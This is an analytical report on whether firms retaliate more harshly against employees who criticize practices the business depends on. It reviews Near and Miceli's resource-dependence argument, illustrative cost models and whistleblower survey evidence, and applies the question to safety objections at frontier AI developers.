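# Do firms retaliate hardest when employees criticize what the business depends on? The resource-dependence argument and frontier AI developers

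## What do retaliation and dependence on a practice mean?

Organizational researchers have argued since 1985 that the more a firm depends on a practice, the more harshly it retaliates against an employee who criticizes that practice. The argument comes from research on whistleblowing and takes its central idea from older sociological work on power. Testing it requires defining its terms, especially "depends", because a firm can also depend on the employee, which makes retaliation milder.

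### Retaliation, whistleblowing and safety objections

Retaliation is harm that an employer does to an employee because the employee raised an objection. Dismissal and lawsuits are the obvious forms, but managers can also drop the critic from meetings or move her to a post where she no longer sees what she complained about. Retaliation is hard to establish because an employer who dismisses a critic will usually give some other reason, which is occasionally true. An outsider therefore has to judge what would have happened to the same employee if she had kept quiet.

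Whistleblowing is one kind of objection. In *Organizational Dissidence*, the management scholars Janet Near and Marcia Miceli (1985) defined it as disclosure, by current or former members of an organization, of illegal, immoral or illegitimate practices under their employer's control, to someone who may be able to act. Later researchers still quote this definition. Some earlier writers had used the word only for disclosure to outsiders such as the press. Near and Miceli also counted internal complaints, because a complaint to anyone besides one's own supervisor goes around the chain of command and so challenges the authority of the people who run the organization. They conceded that internal and external whistleblowing may work differently, and left that question to later research. The whistleblower must also lack the authority to stop the practice, so a chief executive who cancels a dangerous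 product is not a whistleblower.

The word "illegitimate" extends the definition beyond illegal conduct. Near and Miceli used it in the sociologist Max Weber's sense, in which an organization's action is legitimate when its members and the surrounding society accept that it may do such things. For example, some firms once required their employees to buy the firm's products, and the rule lost its legitimacy when employees refused to accept it. The observer judges legitimacy, so an employee can blow the whistle on something lawful. Under this definition, an employee is not blowing the whistle if she suggests improvements to conduct that she dislikes but accepts as legitimate.

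A safety objection is an employee's claim that a product, a release or a training run (the long computation that produces an AI model) is too dangerous to go ahead as planned, whether or not it would break any law. It can be whistleblowing by Near and Miceli's test, if the employee thinks it immoral to expose customers to such a risk and tells somebody with the power to prevent it. But if an engineer accepts that her company has the right to decide how much risk to take, and only thinks it has decided badly this time, her objection is not whistleblowing by that test. Research on employees who reported fraud applies to her objection only by analogy.

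A role-prescribed objection comes from a person whose job is to raise it, such as an internal auditor or a safety tester. The job description may not protect such people, because, as Near and Miceli pointed out, an employer may officially require the report and unofficially press for silence. Their example was a US Defense Department auditor who complained of an involuntary transfer after he reported that a contractor had overcharged for aircraft parts.

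Near and Miceli listed several ways an employer can respond to an objection. It can correct the practice and reward the employee, buy her compliance, isolate her from colleagues, attack her credibility, or punish her as an example to others. They used "retaliate" only for the last. This report's broader definition also includes isolation and attacks on credibility, because both harm the employee. It excludes bought compliance, although that can silence a critic just as thoroughly. For example, a firm that ignores an engineer's objection and promotes her to a comfortable post far from the problem has not retaliated under this definition.

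### Power as the other party's dependence

The idea that Near and Miceli borrowed goes back to the sociologist Richard Emerson. In *Power-Dependence Relations*, Emerson (1962) placed power in the relation between two actors, who might be persons or groups, and derived it from dependence. He objected to treating power as a personal trait because X may dominate Y and take orders from Z, so saying that X has power is meaningless unless one adds over whom.

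An actor A depends on an actor B more heavily the more A cares about some goal that B can help or hinder. A depends on B less heavily the more easily A can reach that goal by a route that does not run through B, with the costs of the other route taken into account. Emerson did not say how the two quantities combine. He thought that an empirical question and fixed only the direction in which each one works. Power, for him, is the amount of resistance in the other party that an actor could potentially overcome, and he set it equal to the other party's dependence:

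Pab = Dba

In the equation Pab = Dba, Pab is A's power over B, and Dba is B's dependence on A. Since B normally has something A wants too, the reverse equation, Pba = Dab, also holds. The power exists even if neither party has yet made a demand.

An engineer depends on her firm for a salary and decent work, and she depends on it less if another employer nearby would offer her both. Emerson made the same point in a footnote about employees with other job openings. The firm depends on the engineer for her labour, and it depends on her less if it could hire somebody as good next month. The firm's power advantage is her dependence on the firm minus its dependence on her, and it can be negative. An engineer at a disadvantage can reduce her dependence by caring less about the job or finding another one. She can also increase the firm's dependence on her by making it care more about what she provides,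 or by joining with colleagues so that the firm cannot simply replace one of them with another.

Pfeffer and Salancik (1978), in *The External Control of Organizations*, built this reasoning into a general account of how organizations behave, called resource dependence. It holds that whoever controls something that another party needs and cannot easily replace has power over that party. Wry, Cobb and Aldrich (2013), in *More than a Metaphor*, observe that the book's theory of power was not new, since it applied Emerson's account to firms. The book did add a clearer view of which resources matter between organizations (money and physical goods, information, social legitimacy) and of the trouble an organization has when the parties it depends on want different things. Dependence is often mutual. Davis and Cobb (2009), in *Resource Dependence Theory*, give the example of General Motors, which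 relied on Fisher Body for car bodies that it could not get in volume elsewhere, while Fisher relied on General Motors as its main buyer.

Emerson's two ingredients reappear here as the importance of a resource and the lack of alternatives to it. Importance has two parts, relative magnitude and criticality, and criticality is easier to miss. Jaquette's course notes on both works, *Resource Dependence Theory Part I, Emerson’s Theory of Power*, illustrate relative magnitude with steel, which makes up a larger share of a carmaker's inputs than of a computer manufacturer's. Criticality is whether the organization could go on functioning without the resource, or without a market for what it produces. A resource can account for a very small part of total costs and still be critical (Nienhüser 2008, *Resource Dependence Theory*). A computer manufacturer may spend little on steel but would presumably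 have to stop its production line without any. Jaquette also lists discretion as a condition. Every organization needs electricity, but the electric company cannot simply refuse to sell it, so it gains less power than the need alone would suggest. An employee who is free to resign, by contrast, does have discretion over her own labour.

Nienhüser reviewed the empirical work on resource dependence theory and judged the theory well confirmed. Davis and Cobb were more cautious about the original evidence on mergers and shared directors, because it compared whole industries, and a pattern among industries need not hold among the firms within them. Wry and colleagues examined every article that cited Pfeffer and Salancik's book in 29 leading journals between 1978 and 2011. They found that the vast majority cited it ceremonially, as a general reference for power or an organization's environment.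 Researchers who did use the theory mostly studied mergers, alliances, boards and executive succession. The claim about whistleblowers therefore comes from a respected theory but has little direct support.

The general theory also does not predict whether a firm will correct a practice or retaliate against the person who complained about it. Nienhüser notes that Pfeffer and Salancik describe many ways for an organization to deal with outside pressure, such as giving in, hiding information and finding other sources of supply, but do not derive when it will choose each one.

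### Dependence on the practice

Emerson defined dependence as a relation between actors. Near and Miceli stretched the idea by applying it to the practice that a whistleblower questions, since a practice is not an actor and has no power over anyone. They asked how critical the practice is, meaning whether the organization needs it to survive, and what other methods are available. Their example was a multinational company whose host country expects it to bribe officials before it may open sales offices. The company can stop if it finds a legal substitute for the bribes, but they expected it to resist stopping if it can't find one.

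The criticality of a practice is how necessary it is to an organization's survival or main goals. Dependence on the practice is how much the organization would lose by stopping it, after accounting for the best available substitute. If a practice earns a company $100 million a year and the best alternative would earn $95 million, the company's dependence on the practice is $5 million a year. A practice that earns only $10 million a year but has no alternative leaves the company twice as dependent. Revenue alone is therefore a poor measure of dependence, although it is often the only one an outsider can get.

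Managers may also misjudge how dependent their firm is. According to Nienhüser, Pfeffer and Salancik held that dependence affects what an organization does only through what its managers notice and how they interpret it. On this view, a firm's treatment of a critic depends on what its managers believe they would lose.

Exposure cost is what an organization expects to lose in lawsuits, regulation, customers or reputation if the criticized practice continues and becomes known. Near and Miceli allowed that this could outweigh the organization's dependence on the practice. A company that learns from an employee that its product may injure people might halt production to avoid the lawsuits that would follow public disclosure, even though it had regarded the product as critical.

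A core practice is one central to revenue or strategy, such as selling the main product or shipping it on time. A peripheral practice is one the organization could drop or change with little effect on either. For a toy maker that earns most of its money from a single magnetic building set, selling that set is a core practice. An employee who wants it withdrawn because children can swallow the magnets is asking the company to give up most of its income. Suppose the company also prints its catalogue with an ink that gives the print-shop staff headaches, and another ink costs only slightly more. Using the current ink is a peripheral practice. The 1985 argument predicts worse treatment for the employee who complains about the magnets than for the one who complains about the ink, even if both are right and polite.

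However, what the critic asks for largely determines which practice is at issue, and so how much the company depends on it. If a stronger glue would hold the magnets in place and the employee asks only for that, the company can make the change at little cost, even though the toy is its main product. The practice at issue is then the use of weak glue, which has a good substitute.

### Dependence on the employee

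A firm's dependence on the employee is how much it would lose if she left, and it discourages retaliation. Near and Miceli reasoned that an organization is less free to punish someone who is essential to its operations or hard to replace, because she may leave and take valuable knowledge with her. Dependence on the practice she criticizes encourages retaliation. Saying only that a firm "depends on what is at stake" in a dispute with an employee doesn't distinguish between these two kinds of dependence, which have opposite effects.

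The toy maker can serve again, with its four possible critics:

| | The company could replace the critic within weeks | The company could not replace the critic |
|---|---|---|
| **The complaint concerns the magnets (core practice)** | A temporary packer: strongest expected retaliation | The set's only designer: the two dependences conflict |
| **The complaint concerns the ink (peripheral practice)** | A temporary printer: little motive to punish, little to prevent it | The only person who can run the press: weakest expected retaliation |

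The theory doesn't predict whether the company will fear losing the toy more than losing its designer. Emerson specified the direction of each influence on dependence but not how the influences combine, and Near and Miceli did much the same for the two dependences. Cases like the designer's are probably not rare, because the people who know a firm's main product well enough to see what is wrong with it are often the hardest to replace. If researchers found that firms treat critics of core practices no worse than other critics, that could mean that dependence on the practice has no effect, or equally that the critics' value to the firm had masked a real effect. A fair test therefore has to measure the firm's dependence on both the practice and the critic.

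A frontier AI developer, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. An employee who calls such a company's newest model too dangerous to release is usually objecting to its main product or the planned release date, and what they object to may be entirely lawful. If the resource-dependence argument holds for these companies, the people best placed to notice a dangerous release run a particular risk in saying so, and the public may hear of the danger late or not at all.

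## Why would a firm punish critics of a practice it depends on?

A firm that would lose a lot by giving up a practice has an obvious reason to keep it. Its reason for punishing an employee who objects is less obvious, since her managers could refuse to change the practice and let her keep working. Near and Miceli treated the refusal and the punishment as separate decisions, and the reasons they gave explain the refusal better than the punishment.

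### Two decisions by the employee and two by the firm

Their model describes whistleblowing as four decisions, always made in the same order. An employee who notices something at work first decides whether it is illegal, immoral or illegitimate. She is more likely to think so if the evidence is unambiguous and the conduct conflicts with her own values or those her employer professes. She then decides whether to report it. That depends on how serious the matter seems, whether she knows where to complain, whether she expects a complaint to change anything, and what she could lose. She has less to lose if she has another job to go to or a family who would support her.

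Once she has reported the activity, the firm decides whether to halt it and then whether to punish her. Near and Miceli expected the firm to halt the activity if it had another way of achieving the same thing, or if its managers thought that inaction would probably be expensive. They expected it to punish her if it could easily manage without her, if managers considered her charge frivolous, or if the activity had no substitute. A firm with no substitute for the activity would therefore be both less likely to halt it and more likely to punish her.

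This model allows for honest disagreement. The managers whose views prevail in a firm may judge an activity by different standards from the employee's, or know something she doesn't, and if they believe her charge is baseless, silencing her may be legitimate. The dismissal of a critic of a firm's main product therefore doesn't show that the firm was protecting the product. Dependence probably makes honest disagreement harder to distinguish from an effort to protect the product, because people whose income depends on a product have a reason to believe it is safe.

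The four decisions can also repeat if an employee who gets nowhere inside the firm goes to a regulator or a newspaper. If she thinks her punishment was illegal, she may report that as well, and the firm may then have two complaints to answer instead of one.

### The firm's two dependences

Near and Miceli predict in their Proposition 9 that organizations are more likely to refuse to halt wrongdoing, and more likely to take reprisals against the whistleblower, when they are "highly dependent upon their wrongful behavior". The refusal depends on how critical the behaviour is and whether it has substitutes. In their example of a multinational that bribes officials so that it can run sales offices, the substitute was giving jobs to the officials' children, which they took to be legal. If the officials accept the jobs, the company can stop paying bribes and the employee's complaint does it little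 harm.

They also cited a finding by Staw and Szwajkowski (1975) that organizations break the law more often when the resources they need are hard to get. If this is right, wrongdoing is more common in firms that would find it hardest to stop, and an employee who reports wrongdoing is more likely than other critics to be asking her employer to give up something it thinks it needs.

The prediction of reprisals has less support. Drawing on Deena Weinstein's *Bureaucratic Opposition* (1979), Near and Miceli reasoned that the more critical the wrongdoing is, the more a complaint about it threatens the organization, and the more likely the organization is to punish or silence the whistleblower. They did not explain how punishing her reduces the threat. Proposition 9 covers both refusal to change and reprisal, but the two do not always occur together. A manager may refuse to change anything and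 leave the critic alone, or he may correct the problem and then dismiss her for going over his head.

A manager of the second kind is defending his authority, and any complaint made outside the chain of command challenges it, whatever the subject. A toy maker could therefore punish an employee who complains about the ink in its catalogue as well as one who complains about the magnets in its main product. The firm's dependence on magnets can explain only the extra retaliation, if any, against the second employee.

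Proposition 8a predicts less reprisal when a firm depends heavily on the employee, either because the whistleblower is powerful or because the organization is small. Near and Miceli expected large organizations to retaliate more because they can more easily hand a departing employee's duties to somebody else. They added that a powerful employee may also be more credible, and that leaders who fear the public will believe her may be more willing to correct what she complains about.

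An earlier test found roughly the reverse of Proposition 8a. Parmerlee, Near and Jensen (1982), in *Correlates of Whistle-Blowers' Perceptions of Organizational Retaliation*, surveyed people who had filed complaints of unfair employment discrimination. Employers were more likely to retaliate against complainants whom they valued for their age, experience or education. Near and Miceli called the results mixed and the measures of dependence crude. Age is a particularly doubtful measure because, by their own account, older employees have put more years into an organization and have more to lose by leaving it. Age may therefore indicate the employee's dependence on the firm at least as well as the firm's dependence on the employee.

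### What each response to a critic achieves

If the firm corrects the practice and rewards the employee, it bears the whole cost of stopping. The other responses on Near and Miceli's list let the practice continue.

A firm that depends heavily on a practice might be expected to offer critics promotions rather than threats, because buying an employee's compliance removes her reason to keep complaining and may cost little compared with the value of the practice. Proposition 9 needs a reason why firms would not usually do this. One may be that an employee who objects on moral grounds won't take the offer and might report it. Another is that colleagues who see a critic promoted may start complaining themselves.

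Isolating her cuts off her information about the practice and leaves her fewer people to tell what she already knows. A firm can also withhold information before anyone has complained. *For Whistleblowing, Bigger Rewards Can Backfire*, from the McCombs School of Business, describes an economic model in which a manager discovers a defect and decides whether to tell a worker, who could either fix it or report it to a regulator. The manager shares the information when the reward for reporting is moderate, but keeps the defect to himself when the reward is very large, because he expects the worker to report it. The researchers derived this from theory and had no data on real firms. If firms do this, it would be hard to detect as retaliation, because the worker never learns enough to object.

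A firm that attacks a critic's credibility only needs to make others listen to her less, even if she keeps talking. Near and Miceli thought this could be the easiest course for an organization that has much more power than the whistleblower.

A firm that punishes a critic as an example is trying to deter her colleagues from raising the same objection. This only works if they notice the punishment and connect it with her complaint. But a firm that fears a lawsuit doesn't want anyone to be able to prove that connection, so it has reason to wait some months before dismissing her, or to describe the dismissal as part of a reorganization. Colleagues who know the people involved may still infer the real reason, even if a court that sees only the paperwork does not.

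### When punishment pays

The model below is this report's own illustration of Near and Miceli's argument, which includes no formula for the firm's choice. It assumes that managers care only about the firm's money when deciding whether to punish an employee who wants a practice stopped.

Let V be what the firm would lose if the practice stopped, after allowing for the best substitute, so that V measures its dependence on the practice. If managers leave the critic alone, the practice is stopped with probability p0. If they punish her, the probability is p1. Punishing her costs R, which includes legal fees, the damage to morale and the loss of her work, so R is larger when the firm depends more on her. The firm's expected loss is p0 × V if it leaves her alone and p1 × V + R if it punishes her. Punishing pays if

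(p0 − p1) × V > R

Suppose that p0 is 0.10, p1 is 0.04 and R is $3 million. If V is $10 million, punishing the critic saves the firm an expected 0.06 × $10 million, or $0.6 million. That is less than the $3 million it costs, so the firm does better to leave her alone. If V is $1 billion, the same punishment saves an expected $60 million, so the firm does better to punish her. The firm breaks even when V is $50 million.

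The table gives the net gain or loss from punishing at these values. The last column uses p1 = 0.15 instead of p1 = 0.04, to represent a punishment that brings publicity and so makes the practice more likely to be stopped.

| Loss if the practice stops (V) | Punishment discourages the critic (p1 = 0.04) | Punishment brings publicity (p1 = 0.15) |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million | loses $2.4 million | loses $3.5 million |
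| $50 million | breaks even | loses $5.5 million |
| $1 billion | gains $57 million | loses $53 million |

Proposition 9 corresponds to the middle column. The critic and her punishment are the same in every row, and the firm's interest in punishing her grows only because it has more to lose. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies* (2026) similarly suggests that AI's high stakes may give wrongdoers an extra incentive to retaliate.

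If V is $10 million, punishment can't pay, because even guaranteeing the critic's silence would save the firm only $1 million in expected losses. If V is $1 billion, punishment pays even when it only cuts the critic's chance of success from 10% to just under 9.7%. Managers with that much at stake don't need much confidence in punishment to think it worth trying.

In the model, the firm's two dependences can conflict, as when the toy maker's irreplaceable designer wants the magnets withdrawn. Suppose that losing her would cost the firm $80 million. Even with V at $1 billion, punishing her would save only $60 million, so the firm does not punish her, as Proposition 8a predicts. But a designer is also more believable than a packer. If she would succeed with probability 0.20 when left alone and 0.08 when punished, punishing her saves an expected $120 million, and the firm gains by it. The employees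 a firm most needs may also be the ones whose objections it most fears. That could partly explain why Parmerlee and colleagues found more retaliation against valued employees, although their survey could not show the employers' reasoning.

### Whether punishment silences anyone

Proposition 9 depends on p1 being lower than p0. If punishment makes the practice more likely to be stopped, greater dependence weakens the incentive to retaliate. Punishing the critic then costs the firm an expected $3.5 million when V is $10 million, and $53 million when V is $1 billion. Managers who expected this would be most reluctant to punish critics of their most important product.

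Some evidence suggests that punishment often has this effect. Near and Miceli cited Alan Westin's case studies of corporate whistleblowers, the great majority of whom considered themselves loyal employees. They first complained inside the firm, believing they were helping it avoid trouble, and went to outsiders only after managers rebuffed and punished them. *Characteristics of Organizational Climate and Perceived Wrongdoing Associated with Whistle-Blowing Decisions* (Miceli and Near, 1985) reports that, in a survey of nearly 8,600 employees of 15 organizations, whistleblowers more often reported to outsiders where the organization seemed dependent on the wrongdoing and threatened retaliation. Neither result gives a value for p1. Westin's cases include only people who went public, so they leave out any employees whom punishment frightened into silence.

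Managers usually won't know which of the two effects to expect. Suppose V is $1 billion and they think punishment will either discourage the critic (p1 = 0.04) or drive her to the press (p1 = 0.15). Punishing her still pays on average as long as they put the chance of the second outcome below about 52%. Retaliation can therefore be a reasonable bet even if it ends up hurting the firm badly. Managers can also make an unreasonable bet if they are too confident that nobody outside will listen to her.

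Evidence on the critics themselves suggests that punishment deters them less than one would expect. Near and Miceli reported two surveys from 1983 in which whistleblowers' willingness to complain again was unrelated to whether they had suffered retaliation, but closely related to whether they thought managers' attitudes had changed. They also cited a 1981 survey by the US Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears federal employees' appeals. About 80% of respondents named the effectiveness of a report as one of the two most important considerations in deciding whether to report, and about 40% named protection from retaliation. Near and Miceli suggested that effectiveness might be a precondition. An employee who expects a complaint to achieve nothing has no need to consider whether she would be punished for it.

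A firm may be able to silence critics of a practice it depends on merely by refusing to change it. Employees who have watched managers reject every objection to the main product may stop objecting, so a heavily dependent firm may have very few retaliation cases. Near and Miceli saw that an organization's dependence could discourage reports in this way, and warned that this effect might be hard to separate from the effect of dependence on how the organization responds to reports. The employees who do object are also unlikely to be typical, since they may have unusually good evidence or another job waiting.

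Punishment may still deter the people who see it. The 1983 surveys covered people who had already blown the whistle, so they can't show how many colleagues saw a whistleblower punished and kept quiet. If punishing one employee discourages ten others from speaking up, the firm may gain from it even when it doesn't deter that employee.

### Whose loss counts

The model treats the firm as a single decision-maker who bears both V and R. In a real firm a manager decides, and the practice may matter much more to him than to the company. Suppose he will lose a $200,000 bonus if the practice stops. With the probabilities used above, punishing the critic is worth an expected $12,000 to him. The company bears the $3 million cost, while he may face only a few unpleasant meetings. He therefore has a reason to punish her even if the practice earns so little that the company would be better off stopping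 it.

The people who decide how to treat critics can also have less at stake in a practice than the firm does. A chief executive about to retire on a fixed pension may have little personal reason to protect a product worth $1 billion to shareholders, but may care a good deal about avoiding bad press in her last year. If the decision-makers lose little when a practice stops, the firm's dependence on it should have little influence on how they treat its critics. Proposition 9 should hold best where the decision-makers have a large stake in the practice, as the founder of a company with one product usually does.

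Who makes the decision may also affect which whistleblower protections work. In *Explaining the Whistle-Blowing Process*, Near, Dworkin and Miceli (1993) reviewed studies of US federal employees before and after a change in the law, of states with and without whistleblower statutes, and of people whose job required them to report wrongdoing. They concluded that legal procedures seemed ineffective in encouraging organizations to respond well to whistleblowers, and that procedures organizations had designed themselves did better.

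The condition for punishment to pay may explain each result. A legal penalty raises R. If the penalty adds $5 million to the $3 million in the example, the break-even V rises from $50 million to about $133 million. The firm would no longer gain by punishing critics of a practice worth between those amounts, but it would still gain by punishing critics of one worth $1 billion. An internal procedure may instead move the decision from a manager whose bonus depends on the practice to somebody in another department whose income doesn't. This interpretation goes beyond what the studies show, and it would fail in a firm where everybody's income depends on the same product.

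### When stopping is the cheaper course

A firm has reason to protect a practice only if continuing it is worth more to the firm than stopping. The consequences of exposure can make stopping the better choice. In Near and Miceli's example, a company halts production of a dangerous product because it fears lawsuits. By their reasoning, such a firm has no motive to punish the employee who warned it of the danger, and may even be grateful.

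This assumes that the firm cannot prevent the exposure. Suppose that withdrawing the magnetic set would cost the toy maker $12 million, while continuing to sell it would cost $200 million in recalls and lawsuits if the danger became public. If the firm leaves the critic alone, there is a 10% chance of that happening, so continuing to sell has an expected cost of $20 million and withdrawal is cheaper. Now suppose the managers believe that punishing her would cut the chance to 4%, and that the punishment would cost $3 million. Continuing to sell would then have an expected cost of $8 million, or $11 million including the punishment, which is $1 million less than withdrawal.

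High exposure costs therefore give the firm a reason both to withdraw the toy and to silence the employee who knows about the magnets. Which it chooses depends largely on whether its managers think they can keep her quiet. If other people could easily discover the danger, for instance from hospital records, punishing her would barely change the chance of exposure, and withdrawing the toy would still be cheaper. Near and Miceli's proviso therefore protects a critic best when she can get evidence from outside the firm and other people have it too. An employer has the most to gain by silencing an employee who alone can prove that a product is dangerous, even though she also has the most valuable information to offer.

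## Do surveys of whistleblowers bear the argument out?

Near and Miceli claim in Proposition 9 that an organization is more likely to refuse to stop a practice, and to retaliate against whistleblowers, when it depends on that practice. This is hard to test with a survey. Researchers have often asked whistleblowers about retaliation but have seldom measured what the organization stood to lose by stopping the practice.

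### Internal auditors

The closest test is a survey of directors of internal auditing that Miceli and Near published in 1994. Internal auditors check a company's accounts and procedures, so raising objections is part of their job. Miceli and Near used a case-control method, comparing people who had faced retaliation with similar people who had not. Retaliation was more likely where stopping the wrongdoing was thought to harm the organization.

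*Whistle-blowers face retaliation*, a press notice about what appears to be the same research, describes a survey of 490 internal auditors who had reported misconduct at their companies. About 8% of them, or roughly 40 people, said they had experienced retaliation. With so few cases, researchers can easily miss a moderate effect, and they tend to overestimate any effect they do find.

Most of the wrongdoing involved waste of company resources, embezzlement, or employees who took bribes or kickbacks. The company is usually the victim of such conduct and saves money by stopping it. Probably few of the auditors, then, were criticizing a practice their company needed, which may be one reason retaliation was so rare.

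If the survey measured dependence by asking for the auditor's own opinion, as such surveys usually do, a further weakness is that he gave it after he knew how his company had treated him. An auditor who lost his job over a report may infer that the practice must have been valuable to somebody. If enough auditors reasoned this way, the answers would link dependence to retaliation even if no manager had considered what the company would lose. An estimate from the company's accounts would avoid the problem, but a company has little reason to provide one.

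Retaliation was also more likely where the wrongdoing harmed the general public. According to the notice, this and the result on company performance suggest that retaliation becomes more likely the more the whistleblower damages the company. That is a broader claim than Proposition 9, because a report can damage a company through lawsuits and bad publicity even if the company could easily give up the practice. Near and Miceli had expected managers to stop the wrongdoing when exposure would be very damaging. The auditors' experience is more consistent with managers thinking they can keep the matter quiet.

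The auditors were more likely to suffer retaliation if their complaint had gone unresolved. Proposition 9 would predict this, but we would also expect it if managers honestly thought the complaint baseless.

Another result has no obvious connection to dependence. Auditors who complained anonymously and were later identified seemed to face more retaliation than those who complained openly. Miceli suggested that managers may doubt the loyalty of an employee who did not come forward and let the company respond. Anonymity may also reflect existing trouble, since auditors who expect punishment have the most reason to hide their names.

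### Federal employees

Miceli and Near's 1985 study, which found that apparent dependence and threats of retaliation were associated with reporting to outsiders, was far larger, with nearly 8,600 employees. However, it measured whether and where people reported wrongdoing, so it bears only indirectly on how employers treated them. Miceli and Near combined the questionnaires with archival records and measures of each organization's climate, then used discriminant analysis, a statistical method that finds the characteristics that best separate groups. People who observed wrongdoing were more likely to report it if they had convincing evidence, if it was serious and if it affected them directly.

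The result on outside reporting does not show that the dependent organizations made the threats. Either threats or dependence alone might drive an employee to a regulator. She may go because managers have threatened her, or because she can see that they will never give up the practice, even if they listen politely.

The measure of dependence is also doubtful. Casal (1992), in *Antecedents of employee responses to organizational wrongdoing*, a doctoral dissertation that reviewed this research, reports that the respondents were US federal civil servants. A government agency does not support itself through sales, so it is harder to say what it would lose by stopping a practice. Casal also reports that a high incidence of wrongdoing distinguished the people who reported outside, while the number of different questionable activities did not. If incidence stood in for dependence, it could easily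 have been a poor measure. An agency where half the staff pad their travel expenses could be better off stopping the practice, while an agency that misled Congress once about a failing project might have lost its budget by telling the truth.

*What Difference Can One Person Make?* (2005) concerns the other half of Proposition 9, whether the organization stops the wrongdoing. In this survey, the organization's dependence on the whistleblower and on the wrongdoing each significantly predicted whether whistleblowing was effective, but the whistleblower's demographic characteristics did not. Under the 1985 argument, an organization should be more willing to stop when it needs the whistleblower and less willing when it needs the wrongdoing. This result is encouraging, but it doesn't establish those directions or show what happened to the whistleblowers.

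### Callers to a support line

The sociologists Joyce Rothschild and Terance Miethe reported in 1999 that retaliation was most certain and severe when the misconduct was systemic, significant, and part of how the organization regularly made its profit. This finding comes closer than any other survey result to the distinction between core and peripheral practices.

The weight of Rothschild's study depends on how its participants were found, which she describes in an interview, *Whistleblowing is bound to increase* (Joshi, 2005). In the early 1990s, *Parade* magazine ran a short article on whistleblowers that included the toll-free number of a support service run by a man in Maryland. He received nearly 1,000 calls and shared the callers' numbers with Rothschild. Everyone she approached agreed to talk, though some were suspicious at first. The study covered 394 whistleblowers and 218 silent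 observers, people who had seen wrongdoing and not reported it.

In Rothschild's sample, employers had fired 69% of internal whistleblowers or forced them to resign or retire, and had done the same to about 84% of those who went outside. The auditors' figure of 8% covers retaliation of any kind. We can't infer much about differences between employers from a gap this wide, because the sample came from callers to a support line, and whistleblowers whose employers thanked them have no reason to call. Rothschild's percentages therefore don't measure the average whistleblower's risk.

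The comparison between kinds of misconduct within the sample is less exposed to this problem. Rothschild's recruitment method may even have biased the results against what she and Miethe found. Suppose some people called because their employers had treated them badly, and others because the misconduct was so serious that it troubled them. Nearly all callers reporting minor misconduct would then have been treated badly, but some callers reporting major misconduct would not have been. This would make retaliation look milder where the misconduct was systemic, but Rothschild and Miethe reported the opposite.

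Hindsight could have produced this result, however. A whistleblower who was dismissed may decide that the whole business was corrupt, when she might have called the same conduct one manager's lapse if the company had kept her on. The finding also combines several possible reasons for retaliation that a test would have to separate. A practice that is part of how a company normally makes money has usually gone on for years, with the approval of senior people, and has harmed more customers than a single lapse would.

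Rothschild also told Joshi that whistleblowing tends to be more common among high performers. If so, the firm's need for its best employees did not protect many of the people in her sample. Parmerlee and colleagues had found something similar among people who complained of discrimination.

### Weak and contrary results

Rothschild's callers worked for many different employers, whereas Rehg, Miceli, Near and colleagues (2008), in *Antecedents and Outcomes of Retaliation Against Whistleblowers*, surveyed military and civilian employees of one large US base. According to a press release from INFORMS, the journal's publisher, 3,288 of 9,900 employees responded, and 37% of them, about 1,200 people, had observed wrongdoing in the previous year.

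The model's factors, as INFORMS lists them, are the whistleblower's power, the seriousness of the wrongdoing, its effect on the whistleblower, and support from colleagues. The list does not include what the base would lose by stopping the wrongdoing, so the study is no evidence against Proposition 9. It does bear on the firm's dependence on the employee. Men with little power suffered more retaliation, as Near and Miceli's Proposition 8a would predict, but power made no significant difference among women. Women suffered more retaliation when the wrongdoing was serious or affected them directly, while neither factor was significant for men.

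One factor, lack of support from others in the organization, mattered for both sexes. Parmerlee and colleagues likewise found more retaliation against complainants whose cases lacked public support. Lack of support therefore predicts retaliation more consistently than any measure of dependence does. But it may itself be partly a result of dependence, because colleagues whose wages come from a product have a reason to keep away from someone who attacks it. Comparing only critics with equal support would then leave out one of the ways dependence leads to retaliation.

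The survey also counted many kinds of treatment as retaliation. The most common were poor performance appraisals (15%), closer scrutiny by managers (14%), and verbal harassment or intimidation (12%). Others included co-workers no longer socializing with the critic (11%) and withheld information (10%). Co-workers who avoid a critic usually have no say over whether the criticized practice continues. Proposition 9 concerns what the organization does, so a survey that counts every form together may blur the effect the proposition predicts.

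*Type of wrongdoing and whistle-blowing* (2011), a study of management accountants that focused on financial fraud, found that the type of wrongdoing affected whether the accountants reported it and how serious they thought it was. Contrary to earlier findings, it found no relationship between the type of wrongdoing and the retaliation they experienced. This is evidence against any simple rule that some offences bring punishment and others do not. It is weaker evidence against the dependence argument, because the type of an offence is a poor guide to what a company would lose by stopping it. One company might need overstated sales to survive, while another might use them only to make its results look better.

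*Whistleblowing in Organizations* (Mesmer-Magnus and Viswesvaran, 2005) is a meta-analysis, which pools the results of earlier studies. It covered 193 correlations from 26 samples with 18,781 participants in total, and concluded that contextual variables might be the best predictors of retaliation. This fits the resource-dependence argument, since a firm's dependence on a practice is part of the context. But few of the earlier studies had measured dependence, so pooling them does not fill the gap. The samples also covered whistleblowing intentions, whistleblowing itself and retaliation, so far fewer than 18,781 people could have reported being punished.

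### Is dependence the cause?

Even if critics of valuable practices do suffer more, the cause may be something correlated with dependence, such as the seriousness of the problem they report. A company's main product reaches more people than its side activities, so more people get hurt when it is dangerous.

Suppose that employers retaliate against 30% of critics who report a serious harm and 10% of critics who report a minor one, whether or not the business depends on the practice they criticize. Suppose also that 80% of complaints about core practices are serious, compared with 20% of complaints about peripheral practices. Employers would then retaliate against 26% of critics of core practices and 14% of critics of peripheral practices. A researcher who hadn't measured seriousness would probably attribute the whole gap to dependence.

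Seriousness could also reduce retaliation. Managers may tolerate a complaint about an obvious danger more readily than a minor one, because colleagues won't think the critic petty and a court would probably take her side. If so, the seriousness of complaints about core practices would hide part of the effect of dependence. The results from the military base don't settle whether seriousness raises or lowers retaliation, since serious wrongdoing went with more retaliation against women and had no significant effect for men.

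Retaliation may also depend on whether employees complain inside or outside the firm. Employers removed a larger share of Rothschild's external whistleblowers than of her internal ones, and Miceli and Near found that outside reporting was more common where the organization appeared dependent on the wrongdoing. Managers might therefore be punishing people mainly for going outside, whatever practice they criticized. However, a firm that needs a practice may ignore an employee's complaint about it, and she may then go to a regulator and lose her job for doing so. Dependence would then have led to her dismissal, and a comparison among external whistleblowers alone would miss that part of its effect. Some employees also go outside only after they have been dismissed, so the route they took can't explain their dismissal.

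Managers may also retaliate because a report threatens their authority, regardless of how much the practice earns. The survey of auditors, though small, helps test this explanation because companies appoint auditors to question what managers do. A report from an auditor is less of an affront than the same report from a packer, so threatened authority is a less likely explanation for the association between retaliation and dependence in that survey.

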